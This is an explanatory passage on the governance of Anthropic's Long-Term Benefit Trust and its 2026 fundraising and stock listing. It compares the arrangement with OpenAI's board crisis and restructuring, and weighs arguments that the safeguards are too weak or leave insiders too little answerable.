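# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside investors since the $380 billion valuation

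## The company, the trust and the money raised in 2026

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It develops Claude, a family of AI models that it sells mainly to businesses and software developers. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president, founded it in 2021 with five others. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects most of its board. Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026.

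Outside investors put more than $200 billion into Anthropic during 2026, through two private funding rounds and the stock market listing, and they expect a return. Years earlier, Anthropic had adopted its legal form and set up the trust so that its directors could put the public interest ahead of profit if the two conflicted. Whether this arrangement can work depends mostly on ordinary company law.

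### Boards, shares and duties

A corporation's board of directors chooses the chief executive, oversees management and approves the largest decisions, such as a merger or a sale of new shares, but it does not run the business from day to day. Shareholders (American lawyers call them stockholders) elect the directors and can usually vote them out.

A share normally gives its holder a claim on money and a vote. The claim covers dividends and part of whatever remains if the owners sell the company or wind it up. Shareholders vote on who sits on the board and on a few fundamental changes, such as a merger or an amendment to the charter, the founding document that a corporation files with the state. Each share has one vote by default, but a charter can create classes of stock that separate the vote from the money. Under Anthropic's charter, the trust's stock carries votes for directors but no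 claim on money, while another class, owned mainly by Anthropic's business partners, carries the claim on money and almost no votes.

Investors in a private company usually buy preferred shares, while founders and employees own common shares. "Preferred" refers to the order of payment. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for preferred shares on typical terms, and a buyer later acquires the whole company for $150 million. The investor can take back the $100 million first, and the common shareholders divide the remaining $50 million. If the company does well, the preference is worth little and the investor converts to common shares to take part in the gain. A stock market listing normally triggers that conversion for everyone. Preferred shareholders also tend to negotiate rights that common shareholders lack, such as a veto over certain transactions or a seat on the board. In 2023 Anthropic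 created a seat of this kind, for a director whom the investors in its Series C round and in later rounds would elect. (Companies label their funding rounds by letter, in order.)

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit. Directors owe a duty of care, which means informing themselves and deciding attentively, and a duty of loyalty, which means not enriching themselves at the company's expense. In an ordinary corporation, they owe these duties to the corporation and its shareholders, and a shareholder who believes directors have breached them can sue. Courts seldom second-guess honest, informed business decisions, so the power to elect and remove directors often matters more than the power to sue them.

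In its 2023 announcement of the trust, Anthropic argued that every main mechanism of accountability pushes directors towards stockholders' financial interests. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock. Lawyers disagree about how far directors may favor customers or the general public over stockholders, but Anthropic argued that directors face this pressure regardless.

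### The legal form and the trust

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter states a public purpose. Its directors must balance that purpose, the shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. Unlike a charity, it can pay dividends, and its legal form does not cap what investors earn.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its stated public benefit, printed on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), commits the company to "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity." Companies file a Form S-1 with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

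That sentence allows directors to hold back a product or spend heavily on safety, and to defend the choice as part of their job. It does not give the people affected any power over the directors. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023, writing that the corporate form lets directors balance competing interests but makes them directly accountable only to stockholders. It offered the trust as the remedy.

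The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects and removes most of Anthropic's directors. It does so through Class T stock, which only the trust holds and which has no economic rights. Anthropic created the stock when it closed its Series C round in 2023, replacing a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" planned in its 2021 investment documents.

The trustees choose directors but do not manage the company. The directors choose and supervise the chief executive, so any influence the trust has over a decision about an AI model must pass through the directors and then the chief executive.

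### The rounds and the listing

On February 12, Anthropic (2026) announced its Series G, a funding round that raised $30 billion and valued the company at $380 billion. The valuation is an estimate of what the whole company was worth, based on the price that investors accepted for their part of it. It is "post-money", meaning that it includes the new cash, so the investors valued Anthropic at $350 billion before they paid, and their $30 billion bought a little under 8% of the company. GIC, a Singaporean sovereign fund, and the investment firm Coatue led the round. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) describes it as one of the largest private funding rounds in the history of the technology industry.

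Series H followed on May 28, raising $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, about two and a half times the February figure (Anthropic, 2026). The investors received roughly 6.7% of the company. Large cloud companies had committed $15 billion of the total earlier.

Anthropic's sales grew faster than its valuation. The company put its run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $14 billion in February and more than $47 billion in May. Investors valued it at about 27 times its run-rate revenue in the first round and about 20 times in the second.

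On June 1, four days after Series H, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the regulator, which allowed officials to review the filing before the public saw it. It filed the public version on October 26 (Anthropic, 2026). On November 18 it priced the offering at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), above the range of $70 to $78 it had indicated, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026).

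Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. They opened at $111.50 and had slipped to about $107 by midday in New York. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as Anthropic’s debut fails to revive AI* (2026) reported that American stocks as a whole fell sharply that day.

The sale closed on November 20. Anthropic (2026) reported that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion. The company received $91.6 billion of this, and selling shareholders received the rest. Seven chip and cloud companies also bought non-voting shares privately at the same price, $83 a share, for about $26.0 billion, which brought the total to $119.5 billion. Some news reports give a total of $107.3 billion because they appeared before the banks running the sale used their option to buy another 147 million shares.

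### What the company is worth now

The share price has swung widely since the listing. It closed below $83 as late as November 25, then rose to $121.04 at the close on December 3, for a market value of $1.58 trillion, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite, the index of all shares on the exchange, fell 2.37% the next day in a sell-off of AI shares. The December 3 figure may therefore already be too high. Anthropic joins the narrower Nasdaq-100 on December 21, and funds that track that index will then have to buy its shares regardless of their managers' views on its governance.

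Published market values for Anthropic use different share counts. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), the offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. MarketWatch's value of $1.58 trillion at $121.04 a share implies only about 13 billion. The larger count probably includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive but do not yet hold. The share price rose 46% in two weeks, but the two published values differ by only about 5% because of the different counts. The December 3 price would value Anthropic at about $2.2 trillion on the larger count, and the offer price would value it at about $1.1 trillion on the smaller one. Valuations in private rounds usually use the broader count, so $1.5 trillion is probably the better figure to compare with the $965 billion of May.

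These sums matter for governance because they determine how much shareholders would lose if the board put safety ahead of the company's value. A safety decision that lowered that value by a tenth would have cost shareholders $38 billion on paper at the February valuation. At the December 3 market value, it would cost them about $158 billion, and many of them would have bought their shares only weeks before.

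Anthropic has not finished raising money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reported from the October filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. He put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The listing added about $118 billion in cash. Anthropic is in no danger of running out soon, which gives its directors some freedom to disappoint investors. But its cash covers only part of its spending commitments, and the rest must come from customers, lenders or further share sales.

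### The question and three answers

Anthropic argued in 2023 that, for most decisions, what is good for its business is also good for its mission, because useful safety research needs the most advanced models and building those takes revenue. The company designed the trust for rarer and larger decisions. Its examples included whether to release a particular AI system at all, and whether its leaders would carefully test a future model for catastrophic risks or rush to be first to market.

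The legal form and the trust constrain Anthropic only if, when mission and money conflict, they lead it to act differently from an ordinary company with the same leaders and opportunities. Good conduct alone does not show this, since founders who care about safety might behave well without a trust. A lack of visible clashes is also inconclusive, because trustees who never remove a director may be powerless, or the directors may be making decisions with the trustees' likely reaction in mind.

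Anthropic and those who agree with it say that its legal form lets directors put the mission first, and that the trust gives them a reason to do so because it chooses most of them. Critics expect investors or founders to prevail despite these safeguards, and Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Another complaint is that insiders answer to too few people, since the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters and ordinary shareholders cannot vote on the directors the trust elects.

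## The case that the trust and the legal form protect the mission

Most of the published case for Anthropic's safeguards comes from people who designed them or work within them. Anthropic gave its reasons when it announced the trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the structure in more detail. Morley is a professor at Yale Law School, and Berger and Simmerman are partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. All three drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, so they know the documents well but were describing their own work for a client.

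### The problem the designers saw

The designers started from a gap in the public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh the public interest but can be held to account only by shareholders. That permission still has some value by itself, as Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained in an interview for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). His example was Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate. Gadinis said a public benefit charter tries to avoid this situation. But directors who used that freedom to turn down such an offer would still face shareholders who had missed a windfall and could replace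 them at the next election.

Anthropic argued that this gap matters more for an AI company than for most others because of externalities, the effects of a transaction on people who never agreed to it. Its examples of harmful externalities were factory pollution, the risks banks pose to the financial system, and the risks weapons manufacturers pose to national security. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate prices and terms with a company before they deal with it, but a family living downwind of its factory has no contract to negotiate. The more a company's conduct affects such people, the less Anthropic expected an ordinary board to serve them.

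Anthropic thought AI might produce larger externalities than any earlier technology, including great benefits to health as well as economic disruption and threats to humanity. Governments usually deal with externalities by law, for example by limiting a factory's emissions. In 2023 Anthropic judged that law and social norms had not caught up with AI, and Morley and colleagues attribute the same belief to its founders. On this reasoning, the trust partly substitutes, within one company, for regulation that would otherwise apply across the industry, and strong AI laws would make it less necessary.

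### The design

In a typical trust, one person gives property to a trustee, who must manage it for beneficiaries, such as the giver's children. The beneficiaries can sue a careless trustee. Anthropic chose a "purpose trust", a form Delaware law also allows, in which the trustees serve a stated aim instead of particular people.

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees, so someone else must be able to enforce the trust. Morley and colleagues write that the trust agreement gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They mention no such right for members of the public.

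The trust's aim is similar to the company's. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances the interests its legal form requires it to balance, including stockholders' financial interests. They therefore have no mandate to pursue safety regardless of the financial consequences. Trustees who tried to halt a very profitable product for a trivial gain in safety would arguably be neglecting the trust's purpose.

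The trustees choose directors through Class T stock, which originally carried a very small financial claim, according to Morley and colleagues, and had none by the time of the listing. The original plan let the trustees elect one of the board's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic committed to a trust-elected majority within four years, which meant 2027 at the latest. One trust-elected director would need two allies to win a vote, two would need one ally, and three could carry any ordinary decision if they voted together.

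Anthropic gave two reasons for going slowly. It wanted time to correct mistakes in an untried structure. It also supposed that a young company works best with simple governance, and that checks matter more as the company matures and affects more people.

The board later grew to seven seats, four of which belong to the trust, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The trust still has a majority of one, so a single trust-elected director can decide a vote by siding with the three directors the trust did not elect.

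The design calls for five trustees. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year of searching and interviewing, and the trustees were to choose their own successors. Morley and colleagues compare this to how a nonprofit hospital's board renews itself. The trustees must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but the trustees make the final choice. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their fellow trustees regularly reconsider whether each should stay.

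Trustees own no Anthropic shares and receive none of its profits. The company pays them only for their time and service, as Anthropic explained when Ben Bernanke, the former US Federal Reserve chair, joined them in July 2026. The reason for this rule is to let trustees judge decisions such as a safety delay on their merits. If a delay cut the share price by a tenth, a director with $10 million of stock would lose $1 million, while a trustee would lose nothing.

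To choose good directors, the trustees need to know something about what the company is doing. Anthropic's charter entitles them to advance notice of certain board actions that could significantly change the company or its business. A separate agreement lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues report that the company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

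Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. Anthropic's 2023 announcement and the lawyers' account support only a right to notice, and neither mentions a veto. The terms may have changed since then, or the article may be loosely describing the trustees' influence through the directors they elect.

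The trustees also advise the board and management on critical decisions, particularly those about the risks and social effects of AI. Anthropic did not expect them to intervene in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy. The trust also comments publicly at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's assessment of its progress towards its mission. Daniela Amodei writes in the report's foreword that she would not expect anyone to take that progress "on faith".

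### Why a seldom-used power could still matter

Supporters argue that the trust can protect Anthropic's mission just by choosing directors, even though executives decide what to build and when to release it. They reason that directors behave differently depending on who can replace them. Anthropic called the trust "a different kind of stockholder" and expected a majority of the board to answer to it as well as to ordinary stockholders. Those directors would then have an incentive to balance the public benefit against stockholders' interests.

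Suppose a rival is about to launch a powerful model, and Anthropic's chief executive wants to release a competing model before outside experts have finished testing it. At an ordinary company, a director who votes to wait must justify the lost revenue to shareholders. At Anthropic, the four directors elected by the trust also know that the trustees, who have no share in that revenue, may ask them why they did not wait. If all four vote to delay, the company delays. The chief executive can count the votes in advance and may never propose the early release, in which case the trustees would have influenced the decision without removing anyone or attending the meeting.

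Ordinary shareholders influence companies in a similar way. They rarely vote directors out, but directors pay close attention to what shareholders want, partly because a vote is always possible.

The trustees also have influence before any dispute begins, because they can choose directors who already care about the mission. Such directors might ask for more testing out of conviction, including in cases the trustees never hear about. This may matter more than the threat of removal, because dismissing a director takes time and cannot reverse the release of a model, while a careful director can raise concerns before the release.

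The trustees' statements are more general. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, said in Anthropic's July announcement that the institutions built around AI "will matter as much as the technology itself". Bernanke described the structure as an attempt to make AI's long-run benefits far outweigh its risks. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who became a trustee in October, spoke of helping to ensure that AI serves humanity in the long term (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). These statements explain why serious people might accept the job, but none of the three trustees gave an example of a decision that the trustees had changed.

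### Why the designers gave shareholders a way out

The features that make the trustees independent also make them hard to correct. The trustees choose their own successors, lose no money if the company does badly, and have no beneficiaries who could sue them. If they became negligent or used their seats to pursue a private cause, ordinary shareholders could not vote them out.

The designers therefore included a shareholder override, a rule that lets a large majority of shareholder votes change or end the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call it "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees' actions. It was one of three ways to make major changes to the trust:

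- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could act alone.

The time limit on agreements between trustees and directors makes sense, because the board's consent is a weak check on the trustees once they have appointed most of its members.

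Anthropic described the difficulty of writing these rules. The trust had to withstand attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, but a design this new was unlikely to be right on the first try. The rules therefore had to allow corrections without letting shareholders change the trust so easily that it offered little protection. Anthropic compromised by raising the shareholder majority required for changes as the trustees gained power. It reasoned that by then experience would have exposed the early mistakes, and a wrong decision about AI would do more damage.

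Both accounts describe the arrangement as an experiment. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". Before adopting the final version, it asked corporate governance scholars and lawyers to look for weaknesses. Among them were Noah Feldman and Seth Berman, who worked with the drafting lawyers. Such a review can catch bad drafting, but it cannot show how trustees and directors will behave when a decision would cost shareholders billions.

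### What investors knew when they bought

Supporters can also argue that investors have weak grounds for complaint if the trust costs them money, because they knew about it when they bought their shares. Anthropic and its lawyers have not made this argument explicitly, but the history of the funding rounds offers evidence for it.

Anthropic's investment documents had included a forerunner of the trust since 2021, and Anthropic presented the later investors' board seat as a way to represent their views directly. By the Series G in February 2026, the company had been describing the trust in public for more than two years. Buyers in the November listing could read about it on the cover of the registration statement, where Anthropic called its capital and governance structure "novel" and said the trust would elect a majority of the board.

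An investor who disliked these terms could have paid less or not invested. Supporters would therefore say that those who did invest cannot reasonably object to a delay for safety.

However, investors did not necessarily know every term. In early October 2026, loops noted that the agreement governing the trust was not public. Large investors in the private rounds may have seen documents that ordinary buyers had not. The structure also changed. Someone who invested in 2023 knew about the trust but could not have known that the co-founders would gain control of general shareholder votes three years later.

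High demand for the shares is also hard to interpret. Investors paid more than the advertised price range in November. They may have accepted the risk that the board would put the mission ahead of their returns, in which case the trustees could probably act without provoking a revolt. But investors may instead have expected the trustees never to cost them money, and would then probably be surprised and angry if the trustees acted.

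Even if this argument is right, it rebuts only the complaint that the trust treats investors unfairly. The trust exists to protect people who never bought shares, and investors' consent cannot show that it protects them.

### How the listing changed the argument

In 2023 the case rested on people with no money at stake, but the 2026 registration statement added a role for the seven co-founders, who have a great deal of money at stake. They own Founder LLC, whose single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, quotes the filing's explanation that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

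The argument is that outside investors cannot win a general shareholder vote while the founders oppose them. A hostile buyer could buy every ordinary share on the market and still lack a majority of the votes. After most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. A buyer would then need more than one annual election to replace most of the directors.

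The filing also allows for the possibility that the Class T stock could one day pass to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. The legal form is therefore a backup for the trust. Anthropic said it planned for such events to preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

This version of the case depends on more confidence in the founders than the 2023 one did. They own large amounts of stock, so they lack the financial independence that the designers required of trustees. Supporters can point to the founders' pledge to donate 80% of their wealth, which Ortutay reports. The pledge weakens the personal motive for profit but does not remove it, since a founder may badly want more money to give away.

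### The premises the argument needs

Trust-elected directors must care enough about the trustees' opinion to act on it. The trust does not stop the company from paying directors in stock. A director who owns valuable shares and is friendly with the chief executive might give little thought to trustees who meet separately and hold no shares. The supporters' case is stronger if the trustees choose directors for their convictions than if they rely on the threat of removal.

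The trustees need independence and good information. Anthropic's executives have a say, but not the final say, in who becomes a trustee, and the company controls most of what the trustees could learn. Morley and colleagues present this closeness as a deliberate balance, because trustees with no connection to the company would understand little about it. The balance works only if executives tell the trustees bad news as well as good before a decision is final.

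Trustees must also be able to recognize a dangerous decision. The registration statement promises expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Generalists may be enough if the main task is to find directors with sound judgment, but they would be at a disadvantage in a technical dispute about whether a model is safe to release.

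The case also assumes that safety and commercial success usually go together. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes the filing's description of a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". If so, a few part-time trustees might be enough, since they would rarely need to act. But if commercial pressure eroded safety through hundreds of small decisions, a body that stays out of daily business would miss most of them. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

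Finally, the shareholder override must be hard enough to use that investors cannot turn to it whenever the trustees cost them money. Its designers wanted a remedy for trustees who fail at their job. But shareholders need only enough votes, whatever their motive, so they could also use it against trustees who had done their job and lowered the share price.

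## The case that the safeguards give way to investors and founders

Zach Stein-Perlman, who followed AI companies' safety practices on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued in 2024 that Anthropic's trust might be powerless. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust or end its powers, but not how large. It had not published the trust agreement, which sets out many of the powers that the trustees, the company and the stockholders have over one another. It also had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Stein-Perlman suspected that the terms were weak because he thought publishing strong ones would do Anthropic little harm.

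Stockholders' power might matter even without a vote. Supporters of the trust expect directors to anticipate how the trustees will react, but the trustees can anticipate stockholders' reactions in the same way. Suppose the trustees are considering a director who would push to delay profitable models, and they expect investors to respond by ending the trust. The trustees may pick a milder candidate to keep their powers, and outsiders would still think the trust was working smoothly.

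Stein-Perlman then obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The charter contained the missing percentages. It also required three quarters of the directors to approve any charter amendment that weakened the trust, so three trust-elected directors on a board of five could block such a change. He found no major problems, which he counted slightly in Anthropic's favor. But he expected most of the stockholders' power over the trust to come from the agreement he could not see.

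He softened two of his objections in the comments under the same post. He had feared that stockholders could use their right to enforce the trust to control it. Someone independent told him that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules, which he welcomed but had not verified. After looking further into who held which shares, he tentatively called the voting threshold "super reasonable". He still wanted Anthropic to publish the agreement, or at least to let someone he trusted read it and report any serious concerns.

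*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out another weakness in the enforcement clause. Stockholders might sue disloyal trustees who harm the company, but they would presumably not sue lax trustees who let it pursue unsafe but profitable strategies. The clause may therefore be useless against negligent trustees, even if it does diligent ones no harm.

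The 2026 filings partly show who holds the votes, which Stein-Perlman could not work out from public documents in 2024. The large investments by Amazon and Google confused him most. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its nearly voteless shares, called Class N stock, belong mainly to strategic business partners. Those partners therefore have little direct say over the trust, although the stock generally gains a vote if they sell it to an unrelated buyer.

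Stein-Perlman also asked how Anthropic could create or transfer voting power, and the filings were less reassuring on this question. The charter he read required the company to give the trust five days to intervene before selling or transferring stock with half or more of all votes. He would have preferred a threshold of 2%. Two years later, Anthropic said in its registration statement that it planned to issue the founders' company a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, immediately before the stock market offering closed.

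### The founders and their employees

Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never held extra voting power, and that the plan to give it to the founders was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. The extra votes also make the founders harder to restrain if their commitment to the mission weakens.

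Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they keep the Class F share, and that they and the employees can overrule the trust with their combined votes, without outside investors' agreement. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which carries votes only on certain limited matters.

If this is right, executives and employees could now also use the shareholder override, which was designed to protect stockholders from the trustees. The trust is supposed to hold those executives to the mission. The founders would still have to persuade a large number of employees, many of whom may have joined because of the company's commitment to safety. But those employees also own stock and would be voting on a proposal from their employers.

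Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, though he sees it as a body for good governance, not AI safety. The trustees might then have to decide, against the advice of the company's researchers, whether a model is too dangerous to train.

The business plan would make that decision harder. Mowshowitz describes its core as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. By his account, Anthropic told investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. It is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants the other measures for slowing AI development to apply across the industry. A director who wanted Anthropic to stop alone would be asking colleagues to accept the loss that the company warned investors about.

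Mowshowitz also thinks the filing understates both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company writes a registration statement to sell shares and avoid lawsuits, so its tone is weak evidence of how the board would act. But shareholders who took that tone at face value would be angrier if the board later gave up a large profit.

### How a mission can lose without a vote

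Many critics think it is a mistake to focus on formal voting power. They start from "amoral drift", a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time.

Suppose a company could earn more by polluting, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers its shareholders a premium. A small shareholder who dislikes pollution knows that their shares will not decide the outcome, so they accept the offer. If most others reason the same way, the bidder wins. Anticipating this, directors who want to keep control may start polluting before any bidder appears. Hart and Zingales suggested that a founder could prevent this with protective charter provisions, shares with unequal votes, or a board like that of a charitable foundation, and Anthropic now has some version of all three.

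These defenses all protect against shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the main danger comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own large stakes in an AI company's future profits and whom the company cannot do without. While an unhappy shareholder can sell or perhaps sue, unhappy researchers can leave for a rival, and an unhappy cloud provider controls the computers that run the company's models.

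AI startups need scarce talent and enormous computing power before they have the cash to pay for them, so they pay partly in stock, which creates superstakeholders. Employees who live on a salary usually prefer a cautious employer that will still exist in ten years, but those with a large block of stock gain far more if a risky strategy succeeds, and AI researchers have little reason to fear unemployment if it fails.

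The chapter considers tying employees' stock awards to safety goals, possibly with an outside body like Anthropic's trust judging whether the company had met them. But safety is hard to measure. An award that pays out after three years also gives a researcher little reason to worry about a danger that may take decades to appear, and recruits would turn down an award that took much longer to pay out.

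Roberto Tallarita, the law professor who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, concluded from OpenAI's experience that a company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). Anthropic's listing only partly met this standard, because it weakened outside investors in general shareholder votes by strengthening the founders, two of whom run the company.

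Some scholars worry about the opposite danger, that mission guardians will cost investors too much. Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a researcher there, examined Anthropic and OpenAI before the listing. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), they argue that this danger can explain why Anthropic gave a supermajority of investors a "kill switch" for removing the guardians. Elsewhere they call the tension between profit-seeking investors and self-appointed guardians "deep and potentially unmanageable". Fortune (2026) reports that they consider Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's, though not because it resolves this tension. People who want a strong trust can accept their explanation of the kill switch and find it alarming, since it implies that investors tolerate the trust partly because they could end it.

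### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

Critics' main precedent is OpenAI, where Anthropic's founders used to work. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money but left the nonprofit's board in control. The board did not answer to shareholders, and OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". It also capped their profits at up to 100 times their investment. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that the cap meant little for Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion and would have reached it only at $1.3 trillion in profit.

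On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had been "not consistently candid" with it. The directors gave the public few details. One of them, Helen Toner, later said they had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, which took priority.

The dismissal surprised employees, and negotiations over Altman's return began within two days, with Microsoft playing a central part. By the evening of Sunday, November 19, the talks had stalled over who should sit on the board. The directors then hired a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that Altman would join it to lead a new research group.

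On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. More than 700 of about 770 employees joined the revolt, according to slides for a law class (Gadinis, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed the letter. By November 22, Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Their successors were mainly senior figures from government and the technology industry.

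Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but its offer made the employees' threat to leave credible. It had assured all of OpenAI's staff of jobs, so they could leave together without risking their careers. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's computers. Altman had said earlier that year that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. Microsoft had reason to end the crisis because its share price had dropped on news of the dismissal.

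The employees had money at stake. Investors were pulling out of plans to buy employees' shares, and some considered valuing OpenAI's stock at zero. After Altman returned, a share sale for employees went ahead and closed in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

None of this proves that employees acted for the money. They may have been loyal to Altman, or angry that the directors had explained so little, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* acknowledges that its account is speculative. The episode is stronger evidence about power than about motive. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but standing by that decision would have left the company with almost no staff.

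### What OpenAI changed in October 2025

OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025, after about a year of planning and negotiation. Its for-profit arm became a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary stock, which removed the cap on investors' returns. Microsoft held about 27% of the new company. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

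The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, negotiated conditions before letting the plan proceed. One condition requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they make decisions about safety and security. On these decisions, they have a stricter duty than directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation.

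The restructuring made OpenAI look more like Anthropic, in that a body responsible for the mission chooses the directors of a public benefit corporation. But Anthropic's safeguards depend on how shareholders vote, while OpenAI's depend partly on whether state attorneys general hold the company to their agreement. Fried told Fortune that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

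### How far the comparison holds

Anthropic's trustees choose directors but do not manage the company, so unlike OpenAI's old board, they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. The four trust-elected directors are in a position closer to that of OpenAI's old board. If they used their majority to dismiss Dario Amodei, they could face the kind of revolt that board faced.

Anthropic's directors might at least foresee such a reaction. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that OpenAI's directors misjudged the reaction because they were far removed from employees' daily experience and from the company's reliance on Microsoft. Anthropic's board includes two co-founders and people with long experience of running large companies. KSL names Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Such a board is less likely to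 cause a crisis by accident, but it may also be slower to act when a crisis is necessary.

The staff's reaction would also depend on what the board decided. When OpenAI's board dismissed a popular leader, employees had a simple demand that nearly all of them could support. A three-month delay to a new model would probably divide Anthropic's staff, and some might welcome it. The precedent is therefore a serious warning about the power to dismiss a chief executive, but a weaker one about less dramatic uses of a board majority.

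Anthropic also differs from OpenAI in that its founders support the trust. Altman fought to return after OpenAI's board removed him, whereas Anthropic's founders helped create the structure that now constrains them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* dates the work on it to "the birth of Anthropic", well before OpenAI's crisis. If investors demanded a risky release and the founders resisted, the trustees and probably much of the staff would side with the founders. The investors could hardly win that dispute by voting, although suppliers could still apply commercial pressure.

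The safeguards look much weaker if the founders themselves want the risky release. They might sincerely believe that losing to a less careful rival would be worse for the world. Trust-elected directors could still refuse, and could dismiss the chief executive if he went ahead. But they would then face the kind of staff pressure that defeated OpenAI's board, from employees with even more valuable stock. And if Mowshowitz is right about the votes, those employees could join the founders in overruling the trust without having to threaten to resign.

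## The case that the structure leaves insiders answerable to too few

Most critics of the trust expect it to do too little. Fried and Reiter accept that it might, but their paper is mainly about the risk that the people guarding a company's mission will use their power badly and nobody will be able to stop them. Some investors complain that they carry Anthropic's financial risk with little say over the people running it. Others object that the trustees act in the public's name but the public has no say.

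### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter study what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

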